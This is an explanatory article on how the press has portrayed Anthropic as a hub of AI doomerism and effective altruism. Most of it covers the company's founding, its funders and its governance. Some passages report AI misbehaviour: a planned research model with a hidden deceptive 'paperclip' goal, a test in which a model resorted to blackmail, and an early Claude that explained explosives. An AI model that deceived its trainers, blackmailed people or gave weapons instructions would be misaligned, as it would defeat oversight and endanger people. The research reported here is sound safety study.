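# Press portrayals of Anthropic as the center of AI doomerism and effective altruism

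## What is Anthropic, and what do "effective altruist" and "doomer" mean?

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that makes the Claude family of AI models. It is a frontier lab, one of the few companies that build the most capable AI models. Seven former employees of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, founded it in 2021. The siblings Dario Amodei, now chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, now president, led the group. Anthropic had 160 employees in July 2023. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, a Fortune article (Nolan, 2026), reports that it had more than 5,000 by November 2026, when its shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange. The company was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, but its value has since slid toward $1 trillion.

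Since 2023, magazine and newspaper features have often portrayed Anthropic as a place where anxious people build a technology they fear. Many of them also tie the company to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The best-known phrase in this coverage comes from the headline of a New York Times feature, *Inside the White-Hot Center of A.I. Doomerism* (Roose, 2023). White House officials, technology investors and the Pentagon later used "doomer" and "effective altruist" to criticize the company.

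### The break with OpenAI

Dario Amodei described Anthropic's founding in an interview, the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. In 2019 and 2020, he and some colleagues at OpenAI were measuring what researchers now call scaling laws. AI systems get better at all kinds of cognitive tasks when they train on more data with more computing power, even if their algorithms are fairly simple. The models the group measured cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train, and the group forecast that the trend would continue at a billion dollars and beyond. If that was right, the technology would reshape the economy and matter for national security, and its makers would have to control systems that are hard to predict. Amodei said OpenAI's leaders broadly accepted the forecast but, in his view, did not take the responsibility that came with it seriously, so the group left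 at the end of 2020.

Reporters have mostly backed this up, but they add personal reasons. Several former employees told Nolan that the founders thought OpenAI's leadership too casual about safety and too untrustworthy to control such a powerful technology. Some also mentioned conflict between Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. A 2026 Wall Street Journal account by Keach Hagey and Berber Jin, republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima, described years of quarrels over power and credit. Many were with Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder whom Amodei wanted kept away from the language-model project. When Altman came to Amodei's house to ask him to stay, Amodei said he would have to report directly to the board and could not work with Brockman.

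The principled motives are hard to separate from the personal ones. Hagey and Jin reported that Brockman once floated selling artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as capable as a person) to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council, and that Amodei was so appalled he considered quitting. His reaction was both an objection about safety and a loss of faith in a colleague. OpenAI disputes part of the story, telling The Atlantic that it had briefly considered becoming an international project but had never considered selling AGI to any country, according to Long Yue (2026), who summarized the magazine's article in Chinese for the news site Wallstreetcn. Amodei said in a June 2026 interview that there is no point arguing with people when you share neither vision nor trust with them (Business Today, 2026).

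The best sign that the disagreement was substantive is a memo, described by Hagey and Jin, that Amodei wrote in his last weeks at OpenAI. In it he contrasted "market" companies, which hope to improve the world by selling products, with "public-good" companies, which study the dangers and opportunities of AGI. He thought the ideal was 75 percent public good and 25 percent market.

The founders made Anthropic a public benefit corporation, a type of for-profit company. The Delaware Code, which governs Anthropic, requires directors of such a company to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's prospectus, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes that benefit as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good.

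Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis used Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter to explain the purpose of the public benefit form in an interview for Ortutay's (2026) Associated Press article, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to police public debate, rejecting his offer would have breached their duty to shareholders because it was so far above what their advisers thought the company was worth. The public benefit form is meant to free directors from that constraint, but it gives outsiders little to enforce. The Delaware statute doesn't specify how much weight directors must give each interest they balance, and directors owe no duty to people just because they have an interest in the public benefit. Experts told Ortutay that Anthropic has wide leeway in deciding how to measure whether it is helping society.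 OpenAI is also a public benefit corporation, so the legal form alone does not set Anthropic apart.

### Effective altruism

*Find the best ways to help others*, written by effective altruists, describes effective altruism as both a philosophy and a movement. The philosophy is to use evidence and reason to find the most effective ways to help people, and the movement is a global network that acts on the answers. People often confuse effective altruism with utilitarianism, the moral theory that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being. The two have a good deal in common, but effective altruism is a project that a person can join without accepting utilitarianism.

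Effective altruism started with comparing charities. Some charities help 100 or even 1,000 times as many people as others for the same money, according to *What is effective altruism?*, an introduction adapted from the movement's website. If so, the choice of charity can matter far more than the size of the gift, since $100 to a charity that is a hundred times better does as much as $10,000 to the other one. Many adherents also take the Giving What We Can pledge, a public commitment to donate at least a tenth of their income for life. More than 3,500 people had taken it when the philosopher MacAskill wrote *The Definition of Effective Altruism*.

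The early causes were mainly global poverty and animal welfare. Over time, as Roose described, many effective altruists moved toward preventing catastrophes that could end human life. These are called existential risks, a term that also covers a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Giving What We Can's *What is effective altruism?* covers both interests. Its list of typical questions includes which charities do the most per dollar and what the greatest threats to humanity are.

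The same arithmetic leads from one to the other. Here is an example with invented numbers. A donor has $1 million. A cheap health measure, say nets that keep off malarial mosquitoes, saves one life for every $5,000, so the money saves 200 lives. The alternative is research that lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million. About 8 billion people are alive, so the expected number of lives saved is

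$$8{,}000{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} = 8{,}000,$$

which is forty times as many. ("Expected" means an average over the possible outcomes. Almost certainly the research saves nobody, and very rarely it saves everybody.) If the donor also counts a trillion people who might live in the future, the figure rises to about a million.

The one-in-a-million figure is the weakest part of this comparison. Researchers can count deaths in villages with and without nets, but they can't run a similar trial for extinction. With these numbers, and counting only people now alive, the two options are equal if the research cuts the risk by one in 40 million. If the true cut is one in a billion, the research saves 8 expected lives, far fewer than the nets. Whether to count people who do not exist yet is a moral question that data can't settle. So a person can accept the method and still give to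 malaria charities, as many effective altruists do.

People who accepted the argument came to see AI as one of the most neglected dangers. They worried about it when most people still thought of rogue machines as science fiction, and some young effective altruists took jobs in AI safety, the research and policy work meant to stop AI systems from causing serious harm. This is largely why Roose found traces of the movement at every major AI lab, and more at Anthropic than anywhere else.

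### Doomers

"Doomer" is a looser term, usually disparaging, for someone who thinks advanced AI may well cause a catastrophe, and "doomerism" is that outlook. Journalists sometimes use "doomer" to name one side in a dispute. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* (Lichtenberg, 2025) opens by setting doomers against optimists, and Anthropic's camp against that of the chipmaker Nvidia. Few people call themselves doomers, and Amodei went on the Big Technology Podcast (2025) partly to hit back at those who call him one.

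People called doomers agree that AI is dangerous but disagree sharply about what to do. On November 19, 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build still more powerful AI without human direction. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had quit Anthropic in September over safety, spoke at the protest. A day earlier, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had signed a public statement accusing the company of warning about such systems while racing to build them first. Its announcement was titled *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed."

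Anthropic's leaders share much of this fear. The prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." But their practical conclusion is nearly the opposite of the protesters'. Amodei argued to Roose that if everyone of good conscience refused to build AI, only people who ignored such scruples would build it. He also expects enormous benefits. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he said he was most hopeful about biology and named cancer, Alzheimer's and schizophrenia as diseases AI might help solve, but added that there may not be much room for error. Calling both Amodei and Coxon "doomers" leaves out their disagreement over whether people who fear AI should build it at all.

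People in these debates often give a "p(doom)", their personal estimate of the probability of catastrophe. Because there is no record of past AI catastrophes to count, the number reflects how strongly someone believes something, much as betting odds do. The only such figure in Roose's feature came from an Anthropic employee, who said over lunch that there was a 20 percent chance of a rogue AI destroying humanity within the next decade. This was one person's guess, and the company never adopted it. The guess is fairly precise because it specifies an outcome, a cause and a deadline. Another person's 20 percent might include people misusing AI, a disaster that kills millions but spares the rest, or any date this century, so comparing the two numbers would mean very little.

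A high estimate does not commit anyone to a particular policy, either, as Coxon and Amodei show. And someone who thinks humanity will very probably be fine can still spend a career on the problem, because by the arithmetic of the malaria example, even a 1 percent chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths among people now alive.

### FTX and the OpenAI board

Having effective altruists around did a company little harm until FTX collapsed in November 2022. FTX was an exchange where customers bought and stored cryptocurrency, and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was the most famous effective altruist. It went bankrupt when customers rushed to withdraw their money and it could not pay them. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

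The damage spread to the movement because Bankman-Fried had presented his fortune as a means of doing good. Critics asked whether reasoning about the greatest total benefit had made it easier to excuse taking customers' money. Mathews and Goldman (2025) noted in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* that he had also paid for work on the dangers of AI. FTX had put $500 million into Anthropic. Roose wrote that by the summer of 2023, Anthropic and many of its employees had distanced themselves from the movement.

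The second blow came on November 17, 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with the directors. Almost the entire staff threatened to leave, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were gone. Two of those directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruist organizations, and many people in Silicon Valley concluded that the movement had nearly wrecked the industry's leading company. Palazzolo's *Anthropic Goes It Alone*, in The Information, reported that during the crisis OpenAI's board approached Amodei about replacing Altman and merging OpenAI with Anthropic. The idea did not get far.

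People still dispute whether effective altruism drove the firing. A 2025 article in The Atlantic, based on interviews with more than 90 current and former OpenAI employees, points to distrust of Altman in particular. According to the summary in Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, told three directors that he did not think Altman should have his finger on the button for AGI. The board had also found that Altman had not been forthcoming about several matters, including a breach of the company's safety-review rules. Directors with no interest in effective altruism could have fired a chief executive over that. But effective altruists had spent years urging people to take seriously the question of who should control AGI, and that question may have made these directors quicker to act than others would have been.

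## What did the first reporters inside Anthropic describe in 2023?

In the spring of 2023, Anthropic let two reporters into its San Francisco headquarters. Kevin Roose of The New York Times spent several weeks there, at the company's invitation, while the staff prepared to release the chatbot Claude 2. Dylan Matthews visited in early May and wrote *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* for Vox. Their articles appeared within about a week of each other in July. Both are long features that draw on visits and interviews the company arranged or allowed.

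The Vox article describes scenes inside the office from May, but its editors updated it on September 25, 2023, after Amazon announced an investment in Anthropic. The headline still mentions $1 billion and a subheading $1.5 billion, while the body puts the company's total fundraising between $2.7 billion and $5.45 billion. The lower total includes Amazon's first $1.25 billion, and the higher one includes the full $4 billion Amazon might eventually invest. Without Amazon, both come to $1.45 billion, roughly what Anthropic had raised by July. The passage on the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no shares and elect a majority of the board, also refers to an unveiling "this fall."

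### Dread over lunch

One Anthropic worker told Roose that he had trouble sleeping because he was so worried about AI. Another, over lunch, put the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent. Some employees compared themselves to Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. People at start-ups normally worry that their app will break or that nobody will like it, but Roose wrote that Anthropic's employees were scared of the very idea of building powerful models and releasing them to people who might do terrible things with them.

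Willison (2023), a software developer who blogs about AI, reproduced the passage in which Roose compares himself to a food writer sent to a trendy new restaurant where the kitchen staff only want to talk about food poisoning. If anything, the comparison understates how hard Anthropic's problem was, because competent cooks know how to prevent food poisoning, while nobody at Anthropic knew how to make an AI much smarter than people reliably safe.

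One person's poor sleep and one guess made over lunch can't establish how many of the 160 employees felt this way. Roose also remarked more generally that not every conversation was about existential risk, but that dread was a dominant theme. That remark is better evidence because it reflects weeks of conversations, though it is still one visitor's impression.

Roose also met people who were calmer. Ben Mann, a co-founder with more say over the company than most of the people Roose quoted, said that Claude's intelligence and empathy had blown him away the first time he talked to it, and that he expected language models to do far more good than harm. "I'm actually not too concerned," he said, citing the safeguards the company had built. Mann hoped for a "safety race" in which companies would compete to have the safest model.

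The fears also differed in kind. Jack Clark, the co-founder in charge of policy, told Matthews that he worried less about AI systems escaping human control than about people misusing them, possibly very soon. His example was an earlier version of Claude that, when asked about explosives for a terrorist attack, had named suitable ones and explained how to make them. Anthropic had fixed this by the time Matthews wrote. The 20 percent estimate, by contrast, was a guess about something without precedent.

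Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief scientist, told Roose that many people arrived at Anthropic thinking AI was important but doubting the long-term dangers, then became concerned when they saw how capable the systems were and how fast they were improving. If he was right, some of the fear came from the work itself rather than from anyone's philosophy. But newcomers were also joining a small company full of worried colleagues, and it would be hard to separate the colleagues' influence from the effect of seeing the models. Kaplan added that some at the company thought AI as capable as a college-educated person might be five to ten years away, or between 2028 and 2033.

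The headline, with its "white-hot center" of doomerism, suggests a story about alarming people, but Roose's ending is much warmer. He wrote that "maybe tech could use a little more doomerism," and wondered how many of the previous decade's problems, such as election interference and destructive algorithms, the industry might have avoided if earlier founders had worried this much. He came to find the company's anxiety reassuring, even if it made Claude "a little neurotic." He had turned the disparaging word into a compliment, but only people who read to the end would have known that. *Howdy pardner*, a newsletter from that week, similarly called the staff obsessed with the existential threat of AI but said this was probably good, since tech companies ought to be aware of the harm they can do.

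### Why build it anyway?

Roose asked Amodei why people so frightened of AI kept building it. He had a new reason to ask, because a leaked fundraising document suggested that Anthropic wanted as much as $5 billion to train a model ten times as capable as the most powerful systems of the day. Amodei gave him three arguments for continuing.

The first was practical. Researchers need cutting-edge models to study those models' problems, and if a careful company never ships anything, people will use models from someone less careful. Matthews opens his Vox article with an example of such research. The researcher Evan Hubinger describes a plan to build a version of Claude that lies. The model would have a public goal, such as giving helpful and harmless answers, and a hidden goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. (The word is an in-joke about a thought experiment in which an AI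 told to make paperclips destroys everything else in the process.) The team would then apply the standard training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, to see whether the hidden goal survived. In this method, people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model learns to produce answers that the second one scores highly.

Kaplan, who was running the meeting, warned Hubinger not to assume that the deception would survive, because ordinary training might remove a crude deception as inefficient. Hubinger agreed, but said that if it disappeared, the team would not know whether the training had worked or whether they had failed to make the model deceptive enough. The experiment could therefore show that standard training can miss deception, if the hidden goal survived, but it could not rule out that a subtler deception might get through.

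David Krueger, then a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, told Matthews that Anthropic had too much faith in learning about safety by testing advanced models, since a deceptive system might have failures that testing would rarely reveal. He wanted Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and Microsoft to agree to stop. Kaplan in effect answered that the alternative was worse. After 15 years as a theoretical physicist, he had concluded that theorists need contact with "some external source of truth," which for AI safety means the models themselves.

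Even if Kaplan is right, it only follows that safety researchers need access to powerful models. Anthropic also had to sell them, because building them took more money than anyone would donate. In a private assessment that Matthews quoted, Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg, a longtime member of the effective altruism community, wrote that a company can study the newest models without publicizing anything, but that wanting a reputation as a top lab "directly incentivizes Anthropic to deploy more advanced models."

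The best evidence against her was Anthropic's decision to hold back a chatbot in 2022. Several employees told Matthews that the company seriously considered releasing Claude to the public that spring. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an engineer, said that in May, about six months before ChatGPT came out, Anthropic had something as capable as ChatGPT but did not think it could release it safely. The staff were also afraid of starting an arms race. The claim about capability is the company's own, and Matthews had no way to test it. If it is right, Anthropic gave up the chance to launch the kind of product that made OpenAI famous, a large sacrifice for a start-up. But Anthropic held back once, before the race had properly begun, and by July 2023 Claude 2 was open to the general public.

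Amodei's second argument was technical. He said "the danger and the solution to the danger are coupled with each other," and his example was constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training Claude with a written list of principles. The model drafts an answer, criticizes it against those principles and revises it. In one case that Matthews described, someone asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, and Claude first recommended being sneaky and discreet. Claude then criticized its answer as practical advice for committing a crime. A model has to understand language well to do this, so a more capable model can be better at correcting itself. This is a good reason to think that some safety methods need capable models. It doesn't show that safety improves as fast as capability, because the same understanding also makes the model more useful for committing crimes.

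The third argument was the moral one, that abstaining would leave AI to the unscrupulous. Roose was less convinced by this, because it reminded him of the claim that only a good guy with a gun can stop a bad guy with a gun, and because it depends on Anthropic's motives staying pure once safety requires sacrifices. Matthews doubted another premise, that the other companies would go just as fast without Anthropic. Pepsi is well behind Coca-Cola, but if Pepsi did not exist, Coca-Cola would probably charge more and introduce fewer new drinks. Similarly, a competitor in second place can make OpenAI hurry. Anthropic's leaders replied that they were not trying to overtake OpenAI, which was easier to believe when Claude had a few hundred thousand users and ChatGPT had more than 100 million.

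Clark's fourth reason, he told Matthews, was that policymakers deal badly with hypothetical risks, so it helps to show them something worrying in a system that exists. Matthews suggested that this sounded like building a super bomb so that people would regulate the super bomb. Clark replied that you have to show people the bomb will come out of this technology, so that they regulate it first. He also called the incentives of corporations "horrendously warped, including ours." At OpenAI, Amodei had championed a promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-minded project that came close to human-level AI first. Anthropic had made no such promise, and Clark did not want it to make many like it, because he thought the commitments that mattered had to come from governments.

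Matthews reached roughly the same conclusion as Roose. He came away understanding why the founders had chosen a private company, and wrote that he would have done the same, partly because a private company could pay more. Anthropic was advertising for a software engineer at $300,000 to $450,000 plus stock, while a national laboratory in Berkeley offered a machine-learning scientist with a doctorate $120,000 to $144,000. He still thought it dangerous to leave AI safety to investors, and closed by asking whether the public should fund it instead.

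### Effective altruists, and who counted as a doomer

Roose wrote that Anthropic's ties to effective altruism were what competitors were "most eager to gossip with me about." Rivals competed with Anthropic for staff, customers and the trust of regulators, and in the summer of 2023, eight months after FTX collapsed, a link to Sam Bankman-Fried's movement was convenient to bring up. Gossip from competitors can be accurate, and Roose could confirm the ties himself, but his sources' eagerness may have affected how prominent the ties became in his story.

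He half-mockingly called effective altruism "Moneyball" for morality, after the book about a baseball team that picked players by statistics. He said a less charitable observer might see it as a way for hyper-rational people to convince themselves that their values are objectively correct. In the office he noticed clothing from the movement's conferences and heard people say "x-risk," short for existential risk. These details help describe the workplace but are weak evidence of what employees believe, since anyone who works in AI safety will pick up the vocabulary.

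Matthews had been to the movement's EA Global conferences, and when he walked into Anthropic he immediately recognized numerous employees from them, including the co-founder Chris Olah. He concluded in Vox that Anthropic "does not identify as an effective altruist company" but that the movement "pervades its ethos." Recognizing employees showed only that they had attended a conference, and Matthews himself had gone as a writer rather than a convert. His other evidence included investors, trustees and an engineer who left disaster relief for AI after consulting an effective altruist career service.

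He also reported that many effective altruists had serious doubts about Anthropic, which is easy to miss when it is called an "effective altruist company." Dixon-Luinenburg was one. The movement had listened for years to writers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who feared that nobody could control a machine much smarter than people. Someone who takes that fear seriously has reason both to join Anthropic and to want it shut down.

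Matthews used "doomer" for Yudkowsky's side. He wrote that a "doomer school" of theorists had lost ground to labs like OpenAI and Anthropic, where staff close to effective altruism were building advanced AI. When Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of leading AI companies that May, Anthropic was invited and "doomier" think tanks like MIRI were not. So within about a week, one major outlet put Anthropic at the center of doomerism and another put it among the companies that had overtaken the doomers. Both portrayals were reasonable, because one reporter was comparing Anthropic with ordinary software companies and the other was comparing it with MIRI, which sounded more pessimistic.

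### What an invitation does to a portrait

Both reporters were open about how close they were to their subject. Roose wrote about his weeks at the headquarters and his meetings with staff. Matthews disclosed that grants from the BEMC Foundation partly paid for Future Perfect, the Vox section he wrote for. The foundation belonged to James McClave, a hedge fund investor who had put money into Anthropic. Bankman-Fried's family foundation had also given the section a grant for a planned 2023 reporting project, which was paused after the fraud allegations came out. Dixon-Luinenburg, his critic from inside the movement, had once been a reporting fellow at Future Perfect.

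Matthews was fairly hard on Anthropic, though these connections may have softened his article in ways readers can't see. He said its case for raising billions in the name of safety could look "more than a little self-serving," and pointed out that it had taken fewer formal steps than OpenAI to bind itself. His closeness to the movement also helped him, because he recognized people an outside reporter would have walked past.

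Roose's access continued after his feature. About ten days later, Amodei was the guest on the podcast Roose co-hosts, in Hard Fork's *Dario Amodei, C.E.O. of Anthropic, on the Paradoxes of A.I. Safety* (2023), and he returned for Hard Fork's *Anthropic’s C.E.O. Dario Amodei on Surviving the A.I. Endgame* (2025). A reporter who hopes for another interview has some reason to be fair, and possibly to be kind. Nothing in the feature looks like a favor, but both reporters left more sympathetic than their hardest questions would suggest. Weeks of conversation with thoughtful people who admit their doubts would make most of us more sympathetic.

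The fear itself may have improved Anthropic's image. Roose wrote that the company's obsession with safety had been good for its image and had given its executives more pull with regulators and lawmakers, and he reported the suspicion that AI labs stoke fear as a backdoor way to market their products. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023), a paper from that December, argues that talk of extinction attracts investment by making a company's technology sound powerful, and draws attention away from present problems such as copyright. It argues that media companies benefit from such talk too. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), which sorted the wording of news coverage by the kind of situation it evokes, found a much larger share of warnings after ChatGPT's release, and more mentions of "AI risks" that never specify the risk. Roose and Matthews were more specific,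 but they were writing for editors and readers who already wanted to hear about danger.

The suspicion has lasted. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* noted that Anthropic raised $30 billion 17 days after Amodei published a long essay on AI's dangers in January 2026. The timing alone is weak evidence, since a company that raises money this often will usually have published something alarming shortly before. A remark that Willison (2026) reproduced is more telling. A member of Anthropic's alignment-science team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that an exercise in which a model resorted to blackmail was meant to give policymakers results "visceral enough to land with people." This is close to what Clark told Matthews in 2023. So some people at Anthropic do want to frighten outsiders, and say so. That is compatible with being frightened themselves, since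 a person who expects a disaster has good reason to make the warning vivid.

The same week that Roose's feature came out, Amodei gave a warning on stage at a Fortune conference that became the headline of Oreskovic's (2023) report, *A.I. could become too independent for us to control*. This shows that he was consistent, but because he was still speaking in public, it doesn't show whether the staff were performing for visiting reporters.

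A better check came in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon quit. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that the warnings were not a marketing stunt, and that many executives and senior researchers tone down their language for the press and express more fear in private. Hubinger, who appears with the lying model in Matthews's opening scene and was by then the head of alignment science, publicly agreed with him and put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Fortune (2026) reported that he also said Anthropic had no plan yet for keeping superintelligence under control and was not clearly on track to get one.

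Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described how many people took Hubinger's post for either a blunder or fear marketing ahead of the stock-market listing. The marketing theory fits badly with the admission that there was no plan, which is an odd thing to tell prospective investors. The post doesn't show how common such fears were among Anthropic's 160 employees in 2023, but it makes it hard to believe that Roose's hosts invented them for his benefit. If Coxon is right, the senior people may have understated their fears.

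The co-founders were willing to discuss the end of the world with Matthews, but they said little about their falling-out with Sam Altman. When Matthews asked why they had left OpenAI, Daniela Amodei spoke of "a different vision" for research and Clark of "stylistic differences," and Matthews noticed how carefully they avoided singling out former colleagues. The quarrels over power and credit that Hagey and Jin described came out three years later.

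Access to one company also leaves a reporter with little to compare it with. OpenAI declined to comment for Matthews's article, and neither feature describes a similar stay at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, where employees may also have been worried. Roose could see that Anthropic was full of dread, but judging whether it was the "center" of that dread would have required knowing how worried people were at the other labs.

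## Which ties to effective altruism did reporters name, and what do they show?

Reporters have named pledges, marriages, investments and board seats that anyone can check, along with thinner evidence such as conference clothing and familiar faces. Their stories tend to treat four separate claims as one: that some of Anthropic's staff are effective altruists, that the movement helped fund and staff the company, that its ideas shape what the company decides, and that the movement controls Anthropic. Each claim takes more evidence to support than the one before it, and a tie can be good evidence for one but not for the next.

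### People

Holden Karnofsky is Anthropic's closest link to effective altruism. He co-founded GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends the most cost-effective ones, and Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker that grew out of effective altruism and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Mathews and Goldman reported in February 2025 that Anthropic had hired him the month before without announcing it. As a "member of the technical staff" under Jared Kaplan, he worked on the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of increasingly powerful models. Anthropic confirmed this. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei. He and Dario Amodei were once roommates, and he and Daniela lived with Dario while they were engaged.

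This tie is stronger now than when Roose and Matthews visited, because in 2023 Karnofsky did not work for his wife's company. He has since led the development of a new version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, according to *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, a March 2026 article in the AI publication Transformer. Transformer disclosed that Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

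Dario Amodei's interest in effective altruism predates Anthropic. He was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, wrote a guest post for GiveWell's blog, and advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions. Transformer named two other signers at the company, Jack Clark and the philosopher Amanda Askell, an early employee. Nobody enforces the pledge, so a signature is evidence of a past promise but not of what someone has given or believes today.

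Askell was the 67th person to sign the pledge. Reporters often add that she used to be married to William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders. Even while it lasted, the marriage was weaker evidence of her views than the pledge, which she signed herself.

The plainest statement from a co-founder is Ben Mann's 2019 blog post, "Why I now identify as an Effective Altruist." Mann was later one of the calmest people in Roose's article, the best-known story about doomerism, and told Roose that he wasn't too concerned about AI. Treating "effective altruist" and "doomer" as interchangeable labels would therefore misdescribe him.

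People from the movement's organizations have continued to join Anthropic. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) described his nearly seven years at the grantmaker, where he eventually led a team that investigated the beliefs behind its priorities, especially about AI. An early summary of the team's hypotheses was "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." He wrote reports on whether AI systems might seek power or scheme against the people training them. He was due to start at Anthropic in mid-November 2025, helping to design Claude's character and constitution.

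A list of prominent names doesn't show how common such ties are among the staff. Transformer said the full web of connections was hard to map and cited no survey of employees' beliefs. The closest it came to a count was a registration list for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees had signed up, three of them recruiters, which was more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined.

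The comparison with other labs is more useful than the count itself, because it supports Roose's impression from 2023 that the movement was more visible at Anthropic than elsewhere. The count is a poor estimate of how many employees are effective altruists. Thirty people are about 0.6 percent of the workforce Anthropic had by November 2026, and somewhat more of its smaller workforce in February. Recruiters may attend only to hire, and many committed effective altruists never go to conferences.

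### Money

Matthews's Vox article describes Anthropic's early investors well. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, invested in the company's first large funding round in 2021. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, are the main funders of what was then called Open Philanthropy. Jaan Tallinn, one of the creators of Skype, and James McClave, a hedge fund investor, also invested, and Matthews counted both as effective altruists. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, joined the same round as Moskovitz, so even the earliest money did not all come from effective altruists.

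The largest sum came in April 2022 from Sam Bankman-Fried and his associates. Matthews named Bankman-Fried, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh among the investors. All three were from FTX or its sister trading firm, Alameda Research, and at least publicly called themselves effective altruists.

FTX's $500 million was about a third of what Anthropic had raised by the summer of 2023. By October 2026 the company had raised $141 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), so FTX's share had shrunk to about a third of one percent. That percentage understates how much the money mattered, because a start-up that can't pay to train its early models can't raise billions later. But it gives a fair idea of how little Anthropic depends on such investors today.

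FTX's bankruptcy managers sold its Anthropic stake in 2024 for at least $884 million, according to Mathews and Goldman, and the proceeds went toward repaying customers. Those customers therefore gained from Anthropic's success, even though the exchange's founder had made the investment embarrassing. The investments by Moskovitz and Tallinn remain part of how Anthropic started, whatever either man has since done with his shares.

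Money may soon flow mostly from Anthropic's staff to the effective altruism movement. The seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, and Transformer expects much of what the company's staff donate to reach charities close to the movement. Some of those charities check the work of AI companies. Karnofsky himself noted that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations for the kind of nonprofit that might review the company's safety claims. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, refuses money from AI companies and their executives. Several others, including the Center for AI Safety, had no published policy on gifts from lab employees when Transformer checked. In 2022 it made sense to ask what the movement's donors might want from Anthropic, but by 2026 it made at least as much sense to ask whether the movement's charities would risk losing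 donations by upsetting Anthropic's staff.

### The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

When Matthews wrote, one of Anthropic's four board members was Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance and represented the investors from the first large round. This was the most direct formal tie, because an employee of the movement's biggest funder could vote on the company's decisions. The tie has since ended, and Muehlhauser does not appear in the seat-by-seat account of the board in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous user of LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers.

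The Long-Term Benefit Trust has attracted more attention, and it takes some explaining. In an ordinary corporation, the directors choose the chief executive. The stockholders elect the directors and can remove them, so directors have good reason to please the stockholders. Being a public benefit corporation doesn't change this, because the public still gets no vote.

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the company's remedy, a special class of stock that only the Trust can hold. The stock lets the trustees elect and remove some of the directors, at first a minority and within four years a majority. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. This arrangement is meant to ensure that most directors owe their seats to people who can't get rich from Anthropic. The company intended the Trust to influence rare decisions, such as whether to take time to test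 a new model for catastrophic risks or rush it out ahead of competitors, and did not expect it to interfere in everyday business.

Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. Matthews thought the list was impressive but noticed that it seemed to draw disproportionately on the effective altruism movement.

| First trustee | Post in 2023 | Link to effective altruism | Still a trustee in October 2026? |
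|---|---|---|---|
| Zach Robinson | Interim head of Effective Ventures US | Effective Ventures supports the movement's projects; he later ran the Centre for Effective Altruism | No, left by January 2026 |
| Neil Buddy Shah | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | Former managing director of GiveWell | Yes, as chair |
| Kanika Bahl | Head of Evidence Action, a global development charity | Evidence Action has long received grants through GiveWell | No, left by January 2026 |
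| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center | Advised Open Philanthropy while sharing a house with Karnofsky and Dario Amodei | No |
| Jason Matheny | Head of the RAND Corporation, a policy research group | None that Matthews named | No |

These links vary a good deal. Robinson worked for the movement itself, whereas Bahl ran a charity that the movement's evaluators admired. Their admiration for the charity is weak evidence of her own philosophy.

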